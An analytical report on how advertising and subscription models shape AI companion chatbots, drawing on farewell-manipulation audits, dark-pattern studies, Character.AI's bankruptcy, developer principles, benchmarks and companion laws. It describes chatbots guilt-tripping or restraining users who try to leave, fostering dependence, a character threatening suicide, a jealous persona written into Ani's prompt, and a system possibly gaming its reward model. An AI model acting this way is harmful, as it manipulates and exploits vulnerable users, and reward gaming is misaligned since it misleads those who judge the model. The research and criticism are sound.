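### Companion apps, My AI and Grok

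For smaller companion apps that sell space through advertising networks, the timing of advertisements affects which user behaviour the app has reason to encourage. HiWaifu plays a video advertisement whenever the user opens a chat. If it earns a fixed amount per video, ten one-minute chats bring in ten times as much as a single ten-minute chat, so the app has little reason to stop someone leaving but a strong reason to bring them back. An app that showed a banner after every fifth message would instead have a strong reason to prolong each chat.

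An app that sells advertising space through a network may gain nothing from steering conversations towards products, because the network can fill the space without knowing what the user and the character discussed. That would change if the app shared the chat text with the network to get a better price.

In 2023, Snap began testing sponsored links in conversations with its chatbot, My AI, so that a question about dinner, for example, could bring up a link to a restaurant. My AI appears in the same list as the user's friends, which may make a commercial suggestion feel more personal.

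xAI promised advertisers paid placement in Grok in August 2025, but Zoltan found no sign of a launch by December 2026. Grok also offers companions. If xAI extended paid placement to them, the recommendation would come from a character to whom the user might be attached. A label could tell the user that a company had paid for the suggestion, but the attachment might still make it more persuasive.

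OpenAI is testing a similar format, Sponsored Agents, outside the main chat. A user who clicks an advertisement in ChatGPT can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). The user has chosen to talk to a seller, so deception is less of a concern than with an unlabelled recommendation. But unlike a banner, the agent can answer the user's objections one by one.

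### Do people notice the advertisements, and do they work?

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its advertisements had no impact on "consumer trust metrics" and that users rarely dismissed them. The company did not explain how it measures trust. A low dismissal rate is also hard to interpret, because people may leave an advertisement alone if they find it useful, don't mind it or haven't noticed it.

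The evidence that the advertisements increase sales has similar gaps. OpenAI cites an online retailer that earned three times what it spent on ChatGPT advertisements over 28 days. Some of the retailer's customers had probably decided to buy before they saw the advertisement, since ChatGPT shows it to people who are already discussing related products. To measure persuasion, OpenAI would have to withhold the advertisement from a random group of similar users and compare what the two groups bought.

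Microsoft's large experiment on advertising in conversation tested only a new way of choosing advertisements. *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Copilot, Microsoft's general assistant. One model decides whether the moment suits advertising. If so, a second model works out what the user might want, searches for advertisements and picks three.

The researchers trained the first model to be cautious. People labelled 30,000 conversations according to whether an advertisement would help, and the training then used these rewards:

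| | Model shows an advertisement | Model shows none |
|---|---|---|
| An advertisement would help | +1 | −1 |
| An advertisement would not help | −2 | +1 |

If *p* is the probability that an advertisement would help, showing it has an expected reward of *p* − 2(1 − *p*), and not showing it has an expected reward of (1 − *p*) − *p*. Showing it is better only when *p* is above 0.6. If the penalty for showing an unhelpful advertisement were the same as for withholding a helpful one, the threshold would be 0.5.

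In one example, a user asks which shade of concealer would suit them. The trained model shows no advertisement because the user wants advice, which Copilot can give directly. GPT-5, following written instructions, would have shown one. Overall, the trained model's rate of unwanted advertisements was 39% lower than GPT-5's, and it found just as many of the suitable moments to advertise.

Microsoft then tested the whole system on Copilot users for 20 days. Ad coverage rose by 74% and revenue per thousand by 22%, but Zuo and colleagues don't specify whether they mean per thousand advertisements or per thousand conversations. If coverage means the share of conversations with advertisements, and the number of conversations stayed the same, a 22% rise per thousand advertisements would have more than doubled total revenue (1.22 × 1.74 = 2.12). A 22% rise per thousand conversations would have raised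 total revenue by only 22%, with each advertisement earning about 30% less (1.22 ÷ 1.74 = 0.70).

Either way, Copilot users saw many more advertisements under a system trained to avoid unwanted ones, which is possible because the old system may have missed many suitable moments. But the results from live users do not report satisfaction, trust, retention or whether people noticed that they were looking at advertising. Before the test, the researchers assessed quality from the user's perspective by scoring how relevant and varied the advertisements were. The model that scored relevance had also supplied rewards during training, so the system may partly have learned to earn high scores from its reward model, much as Meta's V12 did.

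The experiment is therefore good evidence that better selection can raise revenue from conversations. It can't show whether users regretted their purchases, or whether 74% more coverage would make them leave after six months. In the earlier Facebook experiment, hiding most advertisements raised time on the site by only 6%, which suggests that many would stay.

### Does advertising have to corrupt the answers?

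Critics of advertising in chatbots often fear that the model will learn to favour whoever pays. OpenAI's separation of advertising from answers addresses this fear, because an advertiser cannot buy more favourable wording about its products if the model that writes the answer never sees the bids or the advertisements. The company told reporters in May that advertisements "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Zoltan points out that nobody outside OpenAI can verify this, though outsiders could look for obvious failures by asking the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and counting the brands mentioned in the answers.

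That comparison would miss a slower kind of influence. The advertising system reads the conversation, so it still receives information from the assistant's answers. Zuo and colleagues explain that a reply can name products, places or brands that make the user's commercial need more concrete, and Copilot's system treats such replies as good moments to advertise.

Suppose a firm tests two versions of its model. One names specific products in 10% of its replies and the other in 12%. If advertisements can appear only with those replies, the second version creates 20% more chances to show one, although neither version has ever received an advertisement as input. A product team that compared revenue in an A/B test would choose the second. The firm would then probably give subscribers the same model, so comparing free and paid accounts would not reveal advertising's influence on it.

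The team could reach a similar result without looking at revenue, by choosing whichever version people used more. Advertising would make that choice more profitable, and managers would have less reason to question it. Meta's *2026* (2026), which describes what AI does for the company's business, presents a 7% rise in views of Facebook posts and videos as a success of its ranking systems. This example concerns feeds, but it shows how naturally an advertising company describes better AI in terms of more use.

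A firm that sells advertising could still avoid this outcome by keeping revenue out of its decisions about models and rejecting any version that mentions more products unless users are better off with it. OpenAI's pledge to put trust ahead of revenue would require something like this if the company applied it to every launch. Removing advertisements would not be enough, since ChatGPT had none when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update.

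Separating advertisements from answers would make little difference to Meta's characters, because Meta already shows its advertisements elsewhere. A character can make those advertisements more valuable without mentioning a product, for example by asking about the user's weekend.

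## Do companions paid for by users behave better?

Companions that earn their money from users also try to keep them from leaving. In a 2025 audit, Replika, which carried no advertisements, responded to 31% of goodbyes with some form of emotional manipulation, compared with 13.5% for Chai, which did carry advertisements. Advertising therefore can't be the only cause, but it could still contribute, since the two worst apps in the audit, PolyBuzz and Talkie, both carried advertisements.

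### How six apps answered a goodbye

The audit is part of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas and two colleagues. They held 200 conversations on each of six apps, with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges of small talk, the user sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers classified the reply. They found six manipulative tactics:

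- **Premature exit** (34% of manipulative replies) suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
- **Emotional neglect** (21%) implies that leaving will hurt the character.
- **Pressure to respond** (20%) demands an answer before the user goes.
- **Fear of missing out** (16%) hints at something worth staying for.
- **Restraint** (13%) has the character grab the user or forbid them to leave.
- **Ignoring the goodbye** (3%) carries on as if the user had not sent it.

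The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

| App | Sources of revenue at the time | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Advertisements and premium features | 59% |
| Talkie | Advertisements and premium features | 57% |
| Replika | Premium features | 31% |
| Character.AI | Premium features | 26.5% |
| Chai | Advertisements and premium features | 13.5% |
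| Flourish | No advertisements or premium features | 0% |

The three apps with advertisements averaged 43%, and the two that only sold premium features averaged 29%. With just five apps, that gap is weak evidence against advertising. Labelling three of the five "ad-funded" at random would produce a gap at least as large three times in ten.

Chai's low rate is also surprising because in 2023 its engineers described choosing replies that users were likely to answer, which should favour pleas to stay. The company may have changed its method by 2025, or its users may rarely have answered such pleas.

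Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes a public benefit as well as profit. It produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, so its true rate under these conditions is probably below 1.5%, and a companion can evidently let people leave without manipulating them. But Flourish had no premium features to sell, so its good behaviour is not evidence that paying users get better treatment.

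The audit has limits that affect the ranking. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chatted with randomly chosen popular characters, so a high rate there could reflect the characters users write and like. The conversations were also very short, and a model played the user.

The researchers also found that people said goodbye in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish and 23% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The five apps other than Flourish gave manipulative answers to an average of 37% of goodbyes. At that rate, if 12% of conversations include a goodbye, users would meet one of these tactics in about 4% of conversations. But more than half of users said goodbye in the longest conversations, so the tactics mostly reach the people who talk most.

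### Why people stayed, and what it cost the firm

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers asked 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages, mostly taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies in a chat with a fictional app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

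| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The study's headline figure, that manipulative farewells raise engagement by up to 14 times, comes from counting the messages people sent after a farewell that used fear of missing out. Jessie wrote, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", and people naturally asked what it was. The gain in time was 82 seconds. At the $0.001 a minute assumed in the earlier advertising example, the firm would earn about a seventh of a cent from it.

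Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies, as people told the chatbot off. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Guilt played no measurable role, although it might matter more to someone who has known a character for a year. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations, in which 75% of participants repeated that they were leaving and 43% answered politely. One reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

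Another experiment with 1,160 people compared chats of 5 and 15 minutes. The "one more thing" message worked equally well after both, so its effect doesn't depend on an established relationship. The message raised curiosity but didn't change enjoyment.

The harms to the firm varied far more than the benefits. Replies that used restraint or emotional neglect made people much more inclined to quit, warn others and think the company deserved to be sued. Replies that used fear of missing out had no significant effect on any of these. A subscription firm that cared about renewals would therefore have good reason to remove the needy and controlling replies, but little reason to remove those that used fear of missing out, which held people longest.

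Emotional neglect kept people for the shortest time and was one of the two most off-putting tactics, yet it was more common in the audit than fear of missing out. A firm that had tested its farewells carefully would probably have chosen different tactics, whether it sold advertisements or subscriptions. Some of the clinginess may therefore come from romantic fiction in the training data, or from characters that users created, without anyone having calculated its value.

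However, the figures on quitting come from what people said about a fictional app after reading two lines of chat, and nobody measured whether real subscribers left. People attached to a character might forgive, or even welcome, a plea that a stranger finds creepy.

### Dark patterns in five apps

In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues examined the use of companion apps from sign-up to cancellation, not just farewells. One researcher followed a script on each app in three rounds, first as a new user, then exploring the free features, and finally after buying in-app currency and a subscription. Two researchers then independently marked dark patterns in the recordings of the second and third rounds.

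They sorted the patterns into three groups by how each worked. The first affected information through false, missing, late or misleading statements, such as a claim that a character has "infinite" memory. The second affected choices, for example through missing options or a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". The third contained the remaining patterns.

| App | Information | Choices | Other | Total |
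|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 |
| All five | 87 | 100 | 89 | 276 |

Rauh and colleagues did not sort the apps by whether they carry advertisements. HiWaifu most clearly does, since it shows full-screen video ads, and its total of 53 is slightly below the average of 56 for the other four. Replika, for which the researchers describe no outside advertising, has the highest total, the most false statements and the most missing options.

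These totals are too rough to rank the apps, because an app with more screens gives annotators more to mark and a lopsided button counts as much as a false promise. They still make it hard to argue that charging users leads to an honest interface, because much of the deception was about the charges. The researchers marked 15 patterns on subscription pages alone, and four of the five apps were unclear about how to cancel.

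Some apps used the user's relationship with the companion to sell. Paradot told the user it was creating memories, then showed an upgrade pitch when the user tried to look at them. The relationship levels in Linky, Paradot and Replika unlock features such as greater "intimacy".

All five apps also encouraged regular visits. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users currency for opening the app each day, and others sent notifications or had the character express worry when the user had been away. Regular visits benefit firms that charge users too, because a daily visitor is less likely to cancel and has more chances to buy something.

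### Patterns that exploit a relationship

Unlike the two audits, *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* followed people who were attached to a companion. It interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries about their romantic relationships with AI, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chat histories, such as a bedtime conversation.

Chen and Hiniker use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" to benefit the product instead of the user. The idea is older than generative AI. For example, a shopping site uses such a pattern when its button for declining an offer makes the customer feel they are letting someone down. A companion chatbot offers far more scope for these patterns, because its users come to it to look after a relationship.

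The researchers found three groups of behaviour. Companions rushed intimacy, for instance by proposing a romance or insisting they were real. They encouraged dependence by asking for reassurance and ending almost every message with a question. They crossed boundaries with jealousy, unwanted sexual messages and invented quarrels.

One participant used an app called BIMOBIMO, which allowed a limited number of free messages a day. When she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would block her and she would have to win him back. This used up her free messages quickly, and she then had to pay for more, so the firm would profit from the quarrels even if nobody had planned them.

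Revenue models explain other cases less well. ChatGPT had no advertisements for most of its history, but a participant who complained to it about being tired of studying got a reply about whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A woman who had decided to delete Replika, a subscription app, said its farewell "made me second-guess everything".

In the most disturbing case, a participant had formed a relationship with a user-made character on Character.AI, based on a mentally ill character from a novel. The chatbot became possessive, criticised her clothes and threatened to kill itself when she tried to end the relationship. She said the experience had left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

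The interviews show better than any scripted test what attached users can experience, but they can't show how common those experiences are, because the researchers recruited through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and participants chose which chats to share. The paper also describes companions as "designed to" hold on to users, but its evidence is the chatbots' messages, which can have several causes.

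### Ani

Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly instructed its companion Ani to be jealous. xAI launched Ani, an anime-style girlfriend, in its Grok app in July 2025. At launch it offered Ani to subscribers to SuperGrok, which cost about $30 a month.

Ani had an affection score that rose when the user pleased the character. At a high enough level, the character would appear in lingerie and talk more sexually. Replika and Paradot have similar relationship levels, but Ani's reward is more explicit. The score gives users a reason to come back and please the character, and it makes leaving feel like abandoning progress.

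According to press reports that summer, Ani's system prompt described a character who was in a codependent relationship with the user, was extremely jealous and expected undivided adoration. If the reports are accurate, the prompt is much stronger evidence of intent than a clingy reply in an audit, because someone at the company wrote possessiveness into the product. It doesn't establish a financial motive, since the jealous girlfriend is a stock character in the genre and xAI may have wanted publicity as much as subscription renewals.

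The subscription did not prevent any of this and may have helped pay for it. But Ani is an imperfect example of a companion without advertising, because xAI also owns the social network X, which sells advertisements. A month after Ani launched, xAI also promised advertisers placement in Grok. A dependent user could therefore bring the company both subscription and advertising revenue.

### Character.AI

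Character.AI tried almost every way of charging for a companion before it went bankrupt. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that investors valued the company at over $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue. Its characters, most of them written by users, include celebrities, cartoon figures, and self-described therapists and doctors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

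Character.AI earned most of its 2025 revenue from a $9.99 monthly subscription with features such as voice calls, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. The company added advertisements in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures from the chief executive's court declaration, which 404 Media first reported. Subscriptions peaked at $2.8 million a month and total revenue at $5.3 million, while computing cost an average of $10 million a month in 2025. If every subscriber paid full price, the subscription peak would represent about 280,000 people, or 1.4% of the roughly 20 million who used the service each month.

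On those figures, computing cost about 50 cents per monthly user, and total revenue never exceeded about 27 cents per monthly user. Such a firm loses money on long conversations with people who don't pay, so it has a financial reason to let them end the conversation, but also an urgent reason to convert them into subscribers. The farewell audit found manipulative replies to 26.5% of goodbyes on Character.AI in the first half of 2025, before the app introduced advertisements, so advertising there cannot have caused them.

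In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide earlier that year after long and intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. Garcia alleged that these conversations contributed to his death. Other families brought similar cases.

On 20 May 2025 the federal judge in Garcia's case allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The case never reached a verdict because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and several others, which the courts dismissed in October. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records up to 25 October 2026, found that no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

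State governments have continued to take legal action against Character.AI. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) filed a complaint on 8 January alleging that Character.AI encourages self-injury, isolation and psychological manipulation, and exposes minors to sexual content. These allegations are unproven. Because the families settled their cases, little internal evidence is public about how the company chose its models and which measures it tracked. A trial might have produced such evidence, as the New Mexico case did about Meta.

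In late October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. It limited them to two hours a day until then and introduced age checks. Two months later Meta paused teenagers' access to its own characters. Character.AI relied mainly on subscriptions and Meta on advertising, but both faced lawsuits over harm to children and both restricted minors' use of their characters.

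Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing high costs, possible legal liabilities and regulators' attention. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without the legal problems.

On 2 December, Character.AI announced a winning bid of more than $32 million for its app, brand and models, and a separate $20 million bid by Disney, mostly for a licence to Character.AI's technology (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The buyer of the app is a new company owned by a fund of the investment firm Octave Advisors. A court will decide at a hearing on 7 and 8 December whether the sales go through (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026)).

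The sale shows how little protection a revenue model gives users once a firm fails. According to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), state attorneys general told the court that the company's data includes the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. A new owner could acquire the conversations of people who paid $9.99 a month to talk without advertisements. The states also warned that the limits on minors are voluntary, so a buyer could reverse them.

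### Which behaviours follow the money

Some behaviours appear wherever researchers have looked for them in commercial companions, and others depend on how the firm charges.

| Behaviour | Where it appeared | Link to the revenue model |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting a goodbye | Apps with and without advertisements, but not Flourish | Weak |
| Claiming to need or miss the user | Nomi, Replika, ChatGPT and others | Weak |
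| Encouraging daily visits | All five apps in the dark-pattern audit | Weak |
| Selling access to memories or intimacy | Paradot, Ani | Requires users who can pay |
| Quarrels that use up free messages | BIMOBIMO | Requires a limit on free use |
| Video advertisement on opening a chat | HiWaifu | Requires advertising |

The behaviours weakly linked to a platform's revenue model are mostly things the character says. They cost nothing to produce, fit many romantic personas and can help a firm keep users however it makes money. The strongly linked behaviours mostly concern what surrounds the conversation, such as prices, limits and screens, which a firm has to build deliberately.

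Paying for a companion therefore changes the pressure on the user more than it removes it. HiWaifu users must watch a video before talking to the character, while Paradot lets users talk to the character freely but charges for its memories of them. Paradot's approach may be harder to resist, because watching a video only takes time, whereas users who refuse to pay for the memories give up part of the relationship. This fits the earlier prediction that subscriptions discourage companies from annoying users but reward them for making users dependent.

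However, the three studies recorded what companions said and what the apps sold. None measured users' dependence over time, so they cannot show whether subscription companions make users more dependent than ad-funded ones do.

### Why the comparison is unfair

Most of these companies have several sources of revenue. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai sell both premium features and advertising, so the audit compares companies that charge users with companies that charge users and advertisers. Neither this audit nor the dark-pattern audit includes a companion funded by advertising alone.

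Companies also differ in size. Most companion makers are small, and Rauh and colleagues found that the text and images in the five apps they studied were far from the state of the art. A weak model may ignore a goodbye because it has lost track of the conversation, which an auditor could mistake for a tactic. Small firms also have fewer people to test for harmful replies. Meta has far more money for testing, so comparing Meta with Replika would partly mean comparing a large firm with a small one.

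Many companion makers also build on models that other companies trained. Character.AI stopped developing its own models and adapted openly released ones instead. If two companies start from the same model, their characters may plead in similar ways even if one company sells subscriptions and the other sells advertising. Companies that earn money the same way could also have characters that behave differently because they started from different models.

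The apps also attract different users, since Linky opens with sexualised characters while Flourish promises wellness. A scripted tester that behaves the same way on every app partly controls for this. But firms tune their companions on the reactions of their real users, so a company whose users enjoy possessive lovers will end up with more possessive companions.

### A comparison that would settle it

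A single company could remove most of these differences with an experiment. It would use the same language model and characters for everyone and randomly divide new users into three groups. The first would get a free service with advertisements, the second would pay for a subscription after a short trial, and the third would get a free service without advertisements.

The revenue model influences behaviour through the choices a firm makes about its chatbot, so giving all three groups the same finished chatbot would not show its effect. The company would need three teams to develop the chatbot separately. Each month, one team would keep whichever new version earned the most from advertising, another would keep the one that earned the most from subscriptions, and the third would keep the one whose users reported the best sleep, mood and contact with friends.

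After a year, auditors would say goodbye to each version without knowing which one they were testing. They would need about 1,400 goodbyes per version to have a good chance of detecting a fall in manipulative replies from 37% to 32%. They would also ask users how lonely they felt, how many people they had seen and whether they had tried to stop using the chatbot, since a version could reply to goodbyes without manipulation and still make people dependent.

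The harder problem is that a version might become clingy by chance, because one fluke test result in March shaped the changes made in later months. The company would have to repeat the process several times for each revenue model, with different users, to learn whether advertising reliably leads to a different companion. That would be expensive, and an ethics board would reasonably object to letting any version become more manipulative without a rule for stopping early.

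Outside researchers could more cheaply audit the same apps every month and wait for one to change how it earns money. Suppose the share of Character.AI's farewells that were manipulative had risen from 26.5% to 40% in the year after it introduced advertisements, while Replika's had risen from 31% to 35%. Subtracting Replika's 4-point rise from Character.AI's 13.5-point rise would leave 9.5 points that advertising might explain. In reality, Character.AI also cut costs and removed minors from open-ended chat at around that time, so the estimate would still be uncertain. But monthly audits would show whether the farewells changed when the advertisements were introduced or when a new model was released.

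## Can company principles, competition or law change what companions are built to do?

A firm's written principles can rule out clingy replies, customers can abandon a product that gives them, and laws can make them expensive. All three pressures have changed some chatbots since 2025, mainly general assistants and characters that talk to children. There is much less evidence that any of these pressures has changed how firms decide which version of a companion to launch. Microsoft, Chai, Meta and reportedly OpenAI all relied on engagement to make that decision.

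### What three developers promise

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, rules out revenue for OpenAI, and time on the site that doesn't benefit the user, as goals in themselves. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on respecting users' ties to other people, to discourage replies that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as partly a target, not a claim that the models already behave this way.

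OpenAI also began to treat emotional reliance as a safety risk that month. It trained ChatGPT's default model to discourage exclusive attachment, and clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. In its announcement, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In difficult conversations involving such attachment, 97% of the new model's replies met the company's standard, up from 50%. OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and graded them automatically, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But the size of the change suggests that developers can quickly reduce a chatbot's encouragement of emotional reliance by training against it.

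ChatGPT also lacks some features of a companion's persona. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, accepted that a chatbot's steady attention can meet real needs in someone who is lonely or upset. But she argued against giving the assistant a fictional backstory, romantic interests or a fear of death, because these would invite unhealthy dependence.

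Anthropic trains Claude, its general assistant, on a constitution that it rewrote in January 2026. The company wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it and help the person find support elsewhere.

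Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* promises no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on replies and no product placement that users didn't ask for. It gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would look for the cause, while one with advertising would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even advertisements kept separate from the replies would give it a reason to keep people talking for longer and returning more often, although the most useful conversation may be short.

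OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, and says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But the company still tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are reasonable evidence of usefulness when someone comes back to fix spreadsheets, but poor evidence for companions, because a user who has become dependent also returns every day.

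Microsoft AI published a 37-page draft, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, on 14 September 2026. It focuses mainly on human control over very capable AI, and Microsoft intends it to guide models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). This kind of control would do little about clinginess, because a companion could accept every shutdown order from its operator and still beg a lonely user not to log off.

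Product teams don't always share the outlook of the people who write such codes. According to Android Authority's summary of a 404 Media report, the first phase of an internal plan for Scout, a Microsoft agent that manages tasks and schedules, was called "Make people addicted". The phrase may have been a careless way of saying "popular", but a Microsoft employee took it seriously enough to object to it in the press. TokenFeed's *Satya Nadella kills plan to make Microsoft's AI agent addictive* reports that the chief executive stopped the plan, but TokenFeed is a minor site, so this is weak evidence.

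### What the promises cost

Keeping its promise costs the company fairly little, because it earns its money from business contracts and paid subscriptions. Constellation Research interprets the decision as part of Anthropic's focus on business users. In a 2025 analysis of how people used Claude for emotional purposes, Anthropic found that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. Few of its customers would therefore notice if Claude were a dull romantic companion.

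However, Anthropic's own revenue creates some of the incentives it criticises. Subscriptions reward it for retaining users. It also charges developers by the amount of text its models read and write, so a companion app built on Claude would pay it more for longer conversations. Anthropic could still change its mind about advertising, and promises only to be open about its reasons if it does.

Keeping its promise costs OpenAI more potential revenue now than it did in August 2025, because ChatGPT has since begun showing advertisements to users on its cheaper plans, and extra conversations with those users can earn money.

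Anyone can open the Claude app and see whether it shows advertisements, but an outsider would need records of OpenAI's A/B tests and launch decisions to check that the company doesn't favour whichever model keeps people talking. Even visible features are weaker evidence than they seem. For example, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, but its illustration shows two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither of which mentions stopping.

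All three companies mainly sell general assistants. A company that sold only companionship would give up far more by making the same promises. It could also thwart another developer's good intentions by licensing that developer's model and writing a possessive character into the system prompt.

### Scoring models for engagement-seeking

Benchmarks let outsiders test some of these promises. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from five developers for six dark patterns, using 660 prompts. One pattern, "user retention", means fostering a false sense of friendship with the user. Meta's Llama 3 70B did this in 97% of the relevant conversations, the highest rate of any model. Across all six patterns, the models' rates ranged from 30% to 61%, and Anthropic's Claude 3 family did best.

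Habits from preference training are a simpler explanation for Llama's score than Meta's advertising business. Anyone could download Llama 3, so Meta earned nothing directly when users befriended copies that other people ran. The result still matters for companions, because Meta's engineers built their characters from Llama 3.1, the next release in the same family.

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) tested companionship more directly in *INTIMA*. They wrote 368 prompts about 31 behaviours that people show towards companions, and gave the prompts to four models from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. They then sorted the replies by whether they reinforced companionship, maintained a boundary or did neither. All four models reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries, but they differed in which sensitive situations led them to set a boundary.

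HumaneBench, which Building Humane Technology released in November 2025, also tested how easily an instruction could change a model's behaviour. It tested 15 models on 800 scenarios, such as a user who has been chatting for hours. With no special instructions, Meta's Llama models scored lowest on average and OpenAI's GPT-5 highest. When the researchers told the models to disregard users' well-being, about two thirds became actively harmful, while GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and two Claude models kept behaving well. Other AI models graded the responses. Some of these graders came from the same developers as the top scorers, and may have favoured them because they shared an idea of a good answer.

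This last test is the most relevant to companion makers, who write instructions for models they often haven't trained. A developer that makes its model resist such instructions protects users of every app built on it. However, newer versions of the models in all three studies have since been released, and none of the benchmarks tests a character with months of memories about its user.

### Do users punish clingy products?

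People who dislike a possessive companion have plenty of others to choose from. Rijo cites figures showing 337 apps on the market in mid-2025, 128 of them launched that year. Yet the top tenth of apps took 89% of the revenue. Romantic and adult companions alone earned $162.8 million in the first half of 2026, about twice what the whole category had earned a year earlier. These figures show that people will pay for intimacy, but they don't measure whether users like companions that beg them to stay.

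Switching is also harder than the number of apps suggests, because a user who leaves loses the character and its memories. And competition may discourage only some of the tactics that companions use to keep users talking. Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues suggest that users leave over controlling or needy replies to a goodbye, but not over replies that hint at "one more thing". If so, competition would remove the first kind but not the second, which prolongs chats without annoying users.

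GPT-4o is the best-documented case of users defending a model that its developer wanted to replace. OpenAI saw the attachment as early as testing in 2024, when one user told the model, "This is our last day together." In a report that year, quoted by AllSides (2024), OpenAI observed that remembering users' details creates "both a compelling product experience and the potential for over-reliance and dependence".

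On 4 August 2025 OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Three days later it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, and some described the change as losing a friend or partner. OpenAI soon restored the old model for paying subscribers.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but this time the company went ahead.

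A rough calculation suggests that OpenAI could afford the second refusal. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1% would be at most 800,000 people. If all of them paid $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would lose $192 million a year, or about 1% of its annual revenue at the time. At a firm that sold only companions, the people protesting might have been most of the customers.

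The protests don't prove that GPT-4o's admirers were dependent on it, since some preferred it for creative writing and anyone might object to losing a familiar tool overnight. GPT-4o also wasn't known for pleading with people to stay. Users were loyal to its warmth, which in April 2025 had become flattery that OpenAI had to withdraw. The episode is good evidence that demand can lead a developer to return to a model it considers less safe, and that paying customers can create this pressure without any advertising.

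### What the laws regulate

Companion laws differ in how close they come to the firm's incentives.

| What the rule regulates | Example | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | New York's Article 47, in force since November 2025 | Tell users that the companion is not human, at the start and at least every three hours of continued use |
| Treatment of minors | California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Remind known minors every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images |
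| Engagement techniques, for minors | Washington's House Bill 2225, in force from January 2027 | Take steps to prevent listed techniques, such as feigning loneliness when the user tries to leave |
| Engagement as a design goal, for everyone | China's draft rules of December 2025 | Do not make dependence, or the replacement of social contact, an aim of the design |

Disclosure affects the incentive least. A notice costs a company almost nothing, and someone who talked to a companion for two and a half hours every night would never see New York's three-hour reminder. De Freitas and colleagues also found that companions relieve loneliness even when users know they are chatbots. A clear answer still matters to someone as confused as Thongbue Wongbandue was when he asked the chatbot Big sis Billie if it was real.

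New York and California also require firms to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. This requirement addresses the most serious danger, but it does not stop firms from encouraging dependence.

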